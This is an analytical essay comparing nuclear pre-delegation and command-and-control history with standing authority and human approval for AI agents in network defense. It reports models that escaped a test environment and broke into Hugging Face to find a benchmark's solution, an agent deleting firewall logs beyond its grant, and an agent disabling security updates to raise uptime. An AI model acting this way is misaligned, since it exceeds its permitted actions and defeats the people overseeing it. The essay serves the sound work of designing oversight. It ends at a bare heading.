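# Standing Authority for AI Agents and Human Authorization at Machine Speed

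## What standing authority is and why speed creates a demand for it

Standing authority is permission, granted in advance, to take a class of actions under stated conditions without further approval for each one. A captain who orders the crew to fire on any missile that closes on the ship has granted standing authority, and so has a bank that lets its software freeze any account with signs of theft. Under case-by-case authorization, by contrast, a person approves each action before it happens. Governments had to choose between the two during the Cold War, when they decided whether officers far from the capital could ever fire nuclear weapons without a fresh order. Air defense crews and people who defend computer networks face the same choice, and so now does anyone who uses an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps with tools.

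Advance permission allows faster action but removes the chance to catch a mistake before it happens. Nuclear planners call a version of this conflict the always/never problem, because a weapon should always work on a proper order and never go off without one. Much of the pressure to grant standing authority comes from attacks that finish before anyone can respond.

### Permission and ability

Authority is permission to act, which is different from the ability to act. For example, a sailor may be able to reach the firing key without having the authority to turn it, and a commander may have the authority to fire a gun that is broken.

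The two are easily confused in computing because engineers use the word "permission" for a technical setting that determines what a program can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain give an example in their 2026 joint guidance on AI agents. A company gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Nobody with the right to do so had authorized deleting the logs, but the write access made the deletion possible and no other control prevented it.

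Agents can also gain abilities that nobody gave them. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how OpenAI tested several models on a hacking benchmark with the usual safeguards deliberately off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted to escape the test environment and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, in search of the benchmark's solution. So a grant of standing authority to software needs both stated limits and technical controls that keep what the software can do within them.

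A grant also covers a particular kind of action, and one machine can hold several grants at once. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) distinguishes authority, which is what an agent may do, from autonomy, which is how independently it may do it. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message. A security manager could therefore give the agent standing authority to read and flag mail but require a person's approval for each permanent deletion. Zeltser would require a person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible actions and leave low-stakes, reversible ones to the software. This rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply to actions that do serious harm if wrong and are useless if late.

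### A gun and a software agent

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as the last defense against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it tracks incoming objects and fires at those whose speed and course match preset criteria. It is a fixed automatic system, meaning a machine that applies preset rules to sensor data and does not plan. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early argument for banning fully autonomous weapons, treats automatic defenses against incoming munitions as forerunners of such weapons, and reduces a robot's "thinking" to processing "if…, then…" commands. The Phalanx can fire at the wrong target, but the officer who switches it on knows what kind of action it will take, which is to fire its gun.

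An AI agent's actions are harder to describe in advance. The six agencies give "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal. The language model inside the agent chooses the steps, and the agencies warn that the same instruction may produce different actions on different occasions. They also give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which might turn off security updates because they require restarts. This would improve uptime but make the system easier to break into.

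The definition of standing authority requires "a class of actions under stated conditions". That is easy to specify for the gun, but an agent's owner has usually named a result and left the class of actions open. The agencies therefore advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to let designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

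### Three positions for the human

Writers on weapons and on AI use the same three phrases for the human role. Human Rights Watch defines a weapon with a human *in the loop* as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and one with the human *out of the loop* does so without human input. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now applies the same scheme to AI agents. People either approve an agent's actions beforehand, watch and can intervene, or do not review the actions.

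Case-by-case authorization puts the human in the loop, while standing authority puts the human on the loop or out of it. When the person does nothing, perhaps because they are asleep or busy with another alarm, the action goes ahead if they are on the loop but not if they are in it.

The phrases are less precise than they look. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined patch of sky, turns on its own radar, detects the target and calculates how to hit it. A human is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance that follows. Both descriptions are accurate, so a defense ministry can use the more favorable one.

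A person can be in or on the loop and still provide little oversight. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but supervises too little to matter. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favors autonomous weapons but still thinks an operator who rubber-stamps each engagement provides no effective oversight. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, concedes that "in the loop" and "on the loop" are appealing as a simple picture of how people relate to automated processes, but is wary of the reassurance people take from finding a human somewhere in the loop. A person who has four seconds to approve a shot is in the loop by definition, but may not have time to exercise judgment.

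### The time budget

Let T be the time from the first moment at which a defender could notice an attack to the moment at which it does its harm. A defense with a human in the loop works only if

detection time + human decision time + response time < T.

The time left for the person is therefore T minus the time detection and response take. If this is negative, case-by-case authorization fails however good the person's judgment is.

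A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. Defencyclopedia's *How to Shoot Down Anti-Ship Missiles* (2014) puts the radar horizon for such a missile at about 30 km, and the ship's time to react at 20 to 40 seconds if the missile is supersonic and 60 to 120 seconds if it is subsonic. If the radar first detects the missile at 25 km and it flies at 850 meters per second, T is 25,000 / 850, or about 29 seconds. That speed is realistic. RANE's *United States* (2008), an analysis of supersonic anti-ship missiles, gives the Russian "Sizzler" just over 20 seconds to cover its last 10 miles, or roughly 800 to 900 meters per second depending on whether the miles are statute or nautical.

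The person has less than the full 29 seconds, because the defending system also takes time to react. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed a reaction time of 8 seconds for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. Boord and Hoffman calculate in *Missile Defense Problem* that a missile traveling at the speed of sound comes 3.43 km closer during a 10-second delay. At 850 meters per second, a missile would come 8.5 km closer in the same time, a third of the distance available.

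Suppose the interceptor also averages 850 meters per second and must meet the missile at least 5 km out so that the wreckage does not hit the ship. Both cover 5 km between launch and interception, so the interceptor must launch when the missile is still 10 km away. The missile gets there about 17.6 seconds after it first comes into radar view. The system takes 8 seconds to react, so even if detection is instant, the person has under 10 seconds to look at the track, rule out a friendly aircraft and give the order. If the interceptor misses, the missile is about 6 seconds from the ship.

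These assumptions are rounded and the numbers would differ for another ship, but the missile's speed has the largest effect. Under the same assumptions, a subsonic missile at 300 meters per second would leave the person more than 50 seconds. Ten seconds may be enough for an alert operator who is already at the console with permission to fire, but it is not enough for that operator to call a superior, explain, and wait for an answer. So even where a human makes the final decision, a fast missile creates pressure to give the operator authority in advance.

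### The same sum for a computer network

For network intrusions, the usual interval is "breakout time", the time an intruder needs to get from the first compromised machine to another on the same network. The *Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. The average in the company's 2018 report was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

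CrowdStrike long recommended a "1-10-60" rule, which meant detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and remedying it in sixty. That fit comfortably within the 2018 average. With an average of 29 minutes, detection and investigation use up 11, which leaves 18 for a person to approve a response and for the response to take effect. A sixty-minute remedy no longer fits, but cutting one machine off from the network takes less time, and a competent analyst on duty could approve that in time. The rule doesn't help against the 27-second intrusion, because the intruder has moved on before the first minute is up.

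So the average alone is a weak argument for standing authority. The argument depends on the fastest attacks and on nights when no analyst is on duty.

These numbers call for some caution. They come from intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, and CrowdStrike sells fast automated defense. Breakout time is also an imperfect measure of harm, because an intruder can steal data without reaching a second machine. In one 2025 case the theft began within four minutes of first access, and CrowdStrike's 2026 *Threat Hunting Report* describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Columbus quotes a longer time from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, whose fastest cases took 72 minutes from access to theft. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a Unit 42 case in which AI agents helped an attacker get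 through an entire company network in just under ten hours.

By September 2026 CrowdStrike was giving up on breakout time as a measure. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told a conference that breakout time was over and that the 27-second case had been "human speed with better tools." The change came because attackers had begun using AI agents. Columbus reports CrowdStrike's estimate that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, one every 2.4 seconds, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens. Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed a full attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes 42 seconds. Such attacks are still a minority of those tracked, according to the security firm Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*. But partway through the second half of 2026, CrowdStrike had already counted three times as many intrusions by agents as in the whole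 first half.

### Delay that has nothing to do with judgment

A defense can run out of time even when the human decision would have been quick. On September 21, 2026, attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. According to the institute's own timings, reported by Columbus, it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. The volunteers had to assemble in person and worked out their containment plan during those 19 hours.

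Hardly any of the 19 hours can have been spent deciding whether to approve something, so the delay is not good evidence that humans are too slow for AI attackers. A prepared plan and one person on call with the authority to carry it out would probably have removed most of the delay, and a person would still have approved every step. It is less clear whether that would have been fast enough to save the data.

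The 1987 attack on the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf is another example, in which the crew had two minutes to respond. According to a timeline on Station HYPO, a naval history site, the team in the ship's combat center missed an Iraqi jet's turn toward the ship. At 21:07 the jet fired its first Exocet missile from 22.5 nautical miles away. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. At 21:08 the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's weapons, gave permission to arm the decoy launchers and put the Phalanx on standby. At 21:09 the lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the tactical action officer. The missile hit seconds later.

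Two minutes is short, but it is several times what a supersonic missile allows. The officer who could have ordered the Phalanx to fire never received the one fact that would have justified the order. A direct line from the lookout or better training in recognizing a launch would have helped. Putting the gun on automatic earlier would also have helped, but with risks of its own in a gulf full of tankers and airliners.

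In networks, the corresponding delays are mostly organizational. In a September 2026 post for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender may need the consent of whoever owns the server. Defenders can settle some of these matters beforehand, and they can greatly shorten the human step by fully preparing a response so that it needs only one person's click.

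That doesn't help in the 27-second case, and governments are planning for attacks that fast. SecurityWeek reported that on July 7, 2026 the NCSC set out Cyber Shield, a plan to use AI agents for national cyber defense. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Yet the NCSC is also one of the six agencies that jointly advised organizations to keep agents to low-risk tasks and require a person's approval for anything high-impact.

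## The always/never problem and the two kinds of control

Early in the Cold War, nuclear planners faced a starker version of the NCSC's conflict, which the political scientist Peter Feaver framed as the always/never problem. Political leaders wanted weapons that would always work, even after a surprise attack, and would never go off by accident or without a proper order. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber command by Feaver and Geers, describes a trilemma, because leaders also wanted far tighter civilian control than they had over conventional weapons.

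The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* treats the third demand as part of the other two, because only the President can authorize a detonation. Feaver has good reason to keep it separate, since a general with sole custody of reliable, well-guarded weapons could satisfy "always" and "never" with no civilian involved. Officers and politicians may also want different things in a war. Officers may feel pressure to use their weapons before they lose them, while politicians may accept a local defeat to keep the war from spreading.

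### Why serving "always" weakens "never"

In 1958 Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bombers, began testing whether it could keep armed B-52s in the air around the clock, so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them all. The first test was also the first exercise with weapons that had their nuclear components sealed inside (Burr 2010). Earlier weapons needed someone to insert those components, which took time but gave people one more chance to stop. The flights became routine, but they ended after B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 and scattered radioactive debris. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but keeping the bombers on the ground would have prevented both accidents.

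Measures that serve "never" make "always" harder to guarantee. A training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack. As Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*, a study of nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon responded by calling for two independent sources of warning that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. A single fault is now much less likely to produce a convincing alarm. But if an attacker disables one kind of sensor, a real attack may go unconfirmed.

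Simple arithmetic shows why the conflict is hard to escape. Suppose two switches must both close before a weapon can fire, and each closes by mistake in one accident out of a thousand. If the switches are independent, both close by mistake in one accident out of a million, which is the Department of Defense's limit for a nuclear detonation in an accident. But both must also close on a genuine order, and if each fails to do so one time in a thousand, the weapon fails to fire on about two genuine orders in a thousand. If either switch were enough by itself, the weapon would miss only one genuine order in a million, but it would fire by mistake in about two accidents out of a thousand.

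Better switches improve both figures, but designers still face a trade-off. Insensitive high explosive is very unlikely to go off in a fire or a crash, but it is heavier and bulkier than ordinary high explosive, so some US warheads do not use it.

A crisis makes the always/never conflict worse. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that when states enable lower-level commanders to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, nuclear use becomes more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line.

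### Positive and negative control

Positive control consists of the measures that ensure authorized use happens, and negative control consists of those that prevent unauthorized use. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, treats the always/never problem as a question of how to balance the two. ("NC3" is the usual abbreviation for nuclear command, control and communications.)

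Communications that survive an attack are a positive control. The US Navy's E-6B Mercury aircraft can trail a long wire antenna to send very low frequency messages to missile submarines. According to Hays, its crew can also order land-based missiles to launch if the command centers on the ground are out of action.

The best-known negative control is the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. In a 1962 memorandum accompanying *NSAM 160*, President Kennedy's order on the locks, his science adviser Jerome Wiesner listed dangers they might address, including a psychotic individual, unauthorized use by American or allied troops in combat, and seizure by a foreign power. Wiesner thought that locks could not fully deal with seizure until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass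 the lock. Some US weapons now have something close to this, a system that senses tampering and wrecks critical components with no human involved. Still, Narang notes that experts have always regarded permissive action links as a means of delay, because modern ones are difficult but not impossible to bypass.

The two kinds of control depend on each other. American missile, submarine and bomber crews need a code that arrives from outside, so if communications fail, neither a loyal crew nor a rogue one can launch. Feaver and Geers point out that this makes locks incompatible with pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to act in stated circumstances. Pre-delegation was meant for a war in which nobody could reach the political leadership, so a commander with this authority needed everything required to give a valid launch order. That commander could therefore make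 an unauthorized launch look authorized.

### Three meanings of "positive control"

The term "positive control" has two other common meanings, and one of them is nearly the opposite of Narang's. Strategic Air Command used it for a rule that bomber crews who took off on a warning had to turn for home at a set point unless they received a coded order to go on. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, they also had to check that order with their base. "Positive" referred to the need for a definite order, but the nuclear literature that follows Feaver calls this negative control because it prevents an attack that nobody ordered. The rule relied on crews to obey it. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who recalled that no electronic lock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

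In airspace management, positive control means a controller identifies, tracks and directs each aircraft, normally by radar and radio. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control System* (2019) contrasts this with procedural control, in which pilots follow rules published beforehand.

Official language about nuclear weapons is no clearer. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) uses "positive measures" for steps that prevent a launch without orders, and Feaver and Geers write of civilians keeping "positive control" when they seem to mean political control in general. A company that promises "positive control" of an AI agent could therefore mean that the agent will always act on its owner's orders, that it will never act without an order, or that someone is watching it in real time. An agent could meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the other two.

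### When the orders stop

Any system that depends on orders also needs a default for when it loses contact with the people who give them. It can stop, continue under preset rules, or retaliate.

In March 1958 the Air Force chief of staff ordered Strategic Air Command's alert bombers to take off automatically in a defense emergency. Under the turn-back rule, they would return unless ordered to attack. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the State Department, gives the reasoning. Future warning radars would probably give false alarms, and nobody could turn back a missile, but bombers could take off on a doubtful warning and come home. In the terms used for AI agents, the bombers had standing authority to take off but needed case-by-case authorization for the irreversible step of attacking.

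In tests, 95 percent of the aircraft received the order to go on, so the other 5 percent would have turned for home in a real war. That loss was small compared with the danger of having crews attack unless recalled. Suppose that bombers make 10,000 flights on warnings, that 100 of those flights respond to a real attack, and that any message reaches 95 percent of crews. Under the turn-back rule, 5 crews would miss a real order and go home. Under the other rule, 495 would miss the recall and bomb the Soviet Union on a false alarm.

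This calculation assumes that messages fail at random. An enemy who destroys the transmitters makes messages fail exactly when the attack is real, and the whole force then goes home under the turn-back rule. This is the argument for a default of retaliation, which Narang calls "fail deadly" as opposed to "fail safe". The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system provided for a nuclear response, but it was supposed to require physical signs of a nuclear strike, not just lost communication.

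In Britain, each prime minister chooses the default in a handwritten letter to the submarine commanders, kept in a safe on board. Forces News lists four possible instructions for when Britain's leaders are dead: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the submarine under American or Australian command. The list is not official, and Pashby reported in July 2026, in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, that the Ministry of Defence had no document setting out the options. According to Narang, British crews already have everything they need to launch, so they could carry out an order to retaliate without an outside code.

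When radar or radio contact fails, pilots keep flying under published standing procedures, since an aircraft cannot stop in midair.

The default setting matters most because it takes effect when nobody can correct it and because an enemy can deliberately trigger it. A weapon that stops when it loses contact gives an enemy a reason to cut its communications, while one that fires could start a war because of a broken transmitter. The choice also depends on how much a government trusts its own network. Narang mentions rumors that North Korea once relied on its cell phone network to command nuclear forces. An enemy would probably jam that network at the start of a crisis, so a leader in that position has a strong reason to let units fire without further orders.

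### The same settings in an AI agent

An agent that defends a computer network needs positive control in the nuclear sense. It has to be running, hold valid credentials, and be able to receive its owner's orders during an attack, even if the intruder has taken over the login system or cut the connection. A second channel outside the defended network serves the same purpose as the E-6B's antenna.

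Locks should work like the launch code, which comes from outside. Suppose an agent may isolate laptops on its own but needs a one-time code from a manager's phone to shut down the payment server. A hijacked agent can ask for the code but cannot produce it. In the six agencies' example, the agent that deleted firewall logs faced no such lock.

The comparison is imperfect because a warhead does not try to open its own lock, while the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment did something close to that. If a permissive action link only delays a skilled person, a software lock may only delay a capable agent, so someone also has to watch for attempts to open it.

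The default is easy to overlook because software has one even if nobody chose it. If a request for approval goes unanswered, the program eventually either drops the action or carries it out. An intruder who cuts the link to a defensive agent can disarm it if it stops whenever it loses contact, or cause an outage if it disconnects the whole network. A middle course is to let the agent keep isolating single laptops but not start anything larger. Designers also need to define what stopping means, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave the data unusable, whereas a bomber had a base to return to.

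An agent that must act when it cannot reach anyone has the same problem as a commander with pre-delegated authority. It must already hold its credentials, because a lock that required a person's approval would stop it from acting. Its owner has to rely on limits that work without communications, such as which machines the agent can access and how many per hour.

Civilian control also has a counterpart for AI agents. Security staff may want to cut off a hospital server as soon as it looks compromised, while the hospital's director may prefer to tolerate an intruder for ten minutes rather than lose access to patient records during surgery. Whoever is responsible for both the harm from intrusions and the harm from shutdowns should set the agent's limits.

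The United States has kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with people. Hays quotes a policy statement in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential decision to use these weapons.

### Does the problem apply to computer attacks?

Feaver and Geers argue that cyber attacks do not pose the always/never problem as nuclear attacks do, "at least not yet". Leaders accepted the dangers of nuclear pre-delegation because a nuclear strike might otherwise have disarmed the country. Cyber attacks do far less harm, and the damage is often temporary. They also typically move "at human speed", through many steps at which a defender can notice and stop them. A counterattack would take so much human planning that advance permission might not be needed. Feaver and Geers still accept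 that some automated network defense is inevitable.

AI has made the premise about speed outdated. An attack still has many steps, but AI agents now take them far faster than a person can. The premise about planning is also weaker, because the break-in at Hugging Face shows that software can now work out much of an intrusion by itself. A government could give an agent advance authority to counterattack, which was a much more remote possibility in 2017.

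The premise about harm has held up better. The breach at the Dutch institute was serious, but far less so than a nuclear strike. A company can usually survive one successful attack on its network, so "always" can mean "nearly always". "Never" can be looser too. If an agent isolates 1,000 machines a day and wrongly isolates one of them, one employee a day loses some working time, which many companies would accept. That error rate would be unacceptable for warheads, whose designers must keep the chance of a premature detonation under normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

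So the objection is sound for office networks but much weaker for a power grid or a hospital. An attack there could do lasting physical harm and a mistaken shutdown could kill people, so both demands become severe again. Warhead designers can also test a switch and calculate the odds that it will fail, but nobody can yet do that with much confidence for an agent that may respond differently to the same instruction on different days.

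## Assertive and delegative command, and the record of nuclear pre-delegation

Assertive command keeps the ability to use nuclear weapons with political leaders, while delegative command passes it to military commanders early. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) credits the terms to the political scientists Feaver and Scott Sagan. Leaders who choose assertive command care most that the weapons are never used without authorization, and accept that an enemy who destroys the capital may also prevent retaliation. Leaders who choose delegative command care most that the weapons can always be used when needed, and accept that an officer far from the capital could start a nuclear war. The United States gave officers such authority for decades and has since declassified some of the records, so its experience is the best available guide to what happens when a leader grants dangerous authority in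 advance.

### When a state lets go

A missile crew has to turn the keys, so even the most controlling government must at some point give the crew the ability to launch. Narang and Arceneaux therefore both ask when each state delegates, rather than dividing states into two fixed kinds. (Narang acknowledges having used the fixed division in earlier work.) Arceneaux now calls control "delegative" if a state hands over this ability in peacetime, "conditional" if it does so early in a crisis, and "assertive" if it waits until late in a crisis.

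During the Cold War the United States delegated in peacetime, and its submarine crews could launch their missiles without any message from home. China would delegate much later. It has mostly stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and it reportedly rehearses assembling them after absorbing a nuclear attack. Pakistan is Narang's main example of an early handover. It probably keeps tight central control in peacetime, but if the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and send them toward the front with few working locks. Narang suggests that Pakistan might then have ten red lines, one for each brigadier who has a Nasr battery, cannot reach the capital and must judge whether the country's survival is at stake.

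Arceneaux thinks the compromise of an early handover carries its own dangers. An adversary may mistake the preparations for the start of an attack. Officers gain influence just when politicians may want to calm things down, and everyone has poor information. A company creates a similar situation if its defensive agent asks for approval on ordinary days and acts alone once an alert begins. The agent then starts acting without approval in the middle of an attack, when its data are least trustworthy, and staff may never have seen it work that way.

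### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s the United States had hardly any early warning and no efficient way to get a president's order to its forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a history of American launch authority, describes a meeting in February 1956 at which President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon at hand. That April Eisenhower authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved guidelines for a wider grant of authority, and officials spent more than two years turning them into instructions.

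Under the instructions, certain commanders could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained in *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of Strategic Air Command, that an attack might cut communications. They told each commander to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until someone could reach the president or a successor.

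William Burr, who edited the National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), lists the attacks that commanders could answer with nuclear weapons under the instructions, including a submarine firing missiles at the United States, a major assault on large American forces abroad, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Eisenhower wanted to rule out a nuclear response to a skirmish, but a conventional attack could be enough to permit one. For example, if Soviet-bloc armies had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

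The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command all held this authority. Feaver and Geers count up to seven holders between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, all three- or four-star officers. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. He asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to meet the commanders so that all would be of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. According to the National Security Archive, he also did not want the commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe.

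Pre-delegated authority was more limited for the actions that could do the most harm. In the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), national security adviser McGeorge Bundy described four emergencies to President Johnson. In two of them, bombers, missiles or submarines were about to strike the United States, and commanders could use nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea without contacting the president if the delay would let the attack through. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president. The same duty applied after a major assault on American forces abroad, but only so far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command", and the commander could strike only the hostile forces, not the Soviet Union itself.

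That clause about preserving the command gave wide discretion to a general who was about to be overrun. In January 1961, Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place.

### An order that went out of date

Bundy worried about an officer who would act too readily, but Johnson eventually fixed a flaw in the orders themselves. By 1964 the instructions, code-named "Furtherance", allowed commanders who could not reach the president or a successor after a nuclear attack to strike back at the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc. In March of that year General Andrew Goodpaster of the Joint Staff explained that the bloc included every communist state allied with Moscow or Beijing, but not Yugoslavia (National Security Archive,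 2018). China and the Soviet Union had already fallen out by then, and the main nuclear war plan allowed a president to spare China. Commanders acting under Furtherance did not get that option until 1968.

According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting*, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed three changes to Johnson on October 14, 1968. First, commanders would no longer automatically strike both the Soviet Union and China, and could limit the strike if the attack was small or accidental. Second, they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Third, two documents would replace the single one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old arrangement "dangerous." The military chiefs at the meeting agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event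 President Killed* (2012) adds that the new orders would not take effect until every commander had been briefed.

Clifford said the old orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, but Bundy had told Johnson in 1964 that retaliation meant an attack on the Soviet Union. Much of the text is still secret, so it is hard to tell whether Bundy simplified or Clifford exaggerated. Either way, on Goodpaster's reading, an honest commander who followed the instructions exactly could have killed tens of millions of Chinese people in reply to a Soviet attack. Better officers would not have solved this problem, because someone had to review the wording as circumstances changed.

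Later governments took the authority back in stages. Feaver and Geers mention a reported 1976 plan to revoke some or all of it. Even if the government carried out the plan, Knight-Boyle finds that the head of North American air defense apparently kept authority to use low-yield weapons until 1992. Submarine crews could physically launch without outside contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded controls to all submarine missiles. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that nobody outside government knew whether any pre-delegation survived. Knight-Boyle now says it is gone entirely, and quotes General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, who said people gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

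Better warning and communications technology had also reduced the benefits of pre-delegation by making it less likely that a president would be unable to give an order in time. The withdrawal therefore does not prove that pre-delegation was foolish in 1957.

### The case for and against

Feaver and Geers argue that pre-delegation was better than the other ways of coping with a dead or unreachable president. Under presidential succession, all the president's powers pass down a list of civilians, many of whom might also be dead and few of whom would be ready to manage a nuclear war. In March 1964, when the country had no vice president, even Johnson's military aide got the order wrong, noting that power would pass to the defense secretary when the Speaker of the House was next in line. If command instead passed automatically down the military hierarchy, several people might each think they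 were in charge as communications failed and recovered. Pre-delegation avoids much of this confusion because the president hands over one conditional power, chooses how narrow to make it, and remains the legal source of the order. It also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive any attack.

The main argument against pre-delegation is that it depends on the people who hold the authority. Locks on the weapons would defeat its purpose, so Feaver and Geers find the risk tolerable only if commanders act with complete integrity.

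Integrity here requires a commander to be honest, to be willing to stay within the grant, and to understand it as the president does. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. The instructions that Eisenhower approved two years later covered a reply to an attack, not a first strike on planes still on the runway. LeMay could have been loyal and still have started a war that Eisenhower did not want. Gates's briefings were meant to prevent such differences in understanding. The conditions for using the authority never arose, and no commander used it, so nobody knows how well the briefings worked.

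Feaver and Geers also raise practical difficulties with pre-delegation. Vague instructions leave too much to the commander, while very specific ones may not fit the war that occurs. Publicizing the arrangement helps deter an enemy but also shows it what to attack. Secrecy causes political problems, as when Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that commanders held any such authority and never corrected the statement.

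Feaver and Geers also ask how authority returns to the president or a successor. Formally, the grant expired as soon as either could be reached. But if a radio link came back twenty minutes after a general had begun issuing orders, the president would not know which orders had gone out, some crews might be out of contact, and nobody could recall a missile. They offer no solution beyond restoring communications, and software creates versions of the problem that are at least as difficult.

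The case for pre-delegation is strongest for defensive weapons. An air defense missile is useful for only a few minutes, and one fired in error would explode mainly over the United States or Canada. A mistaken strike on Soviet soil would have put far more pressure on the Soviet Union to escalate. But a defensive weapon can still explode over an ally. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and try to restrict the weapons or even expel American forces. Still, the rule behind Bundy's four cases seems right: the less time there is and the less harm a mistake would do, the stronger the case for letting the commander act without asking.

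### An agent in the commander's place

This rule is fairly easy to apply to AI agents. Cutting a laptop off from the company's own network resembles the defensive cases, while striking back at an attacker's computers resembles retaliation and needs much tighter control. Eisenhower's other safeguards are harder to copy because they depended on who the commanders were.

Eisenhower gave the authority to a handful of senior officers with long careers, who could be questioned in person. They knew what a nuclear war would mean and did not want one. They could also lose their careers or face a court-martial. A company that deploys an agent has to go on the agent's instructions, whatever its developer discloses about its training, and the results of tests, and it cannot usefully threaten the agent with punishment.

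A company can put an agent through thousands of staged attacks before giving it any authority, which Eisenhower could not do with generals such as LeMay. But staged attacks contain only what the testers thought of, and an agent can still act in ways its owner never intended, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Good test results therefore justify trusting an agent in situations that resemble the tests, which is a much narrower trust than Eisenhower needed to have in his generals.

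Eisenhower chose people he trusted and then gave them enormous power. The owner of an agent has to work in the opposite order, first asking how much damage the agent could do if it completely misread its grant of authority or an intruder took control of it, and then limiting the grant so that the damage would be tolerable. The drawback is that this rules out advance authority to shut down a hospital's systems, even when delay is dangerous.

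### How many delegates

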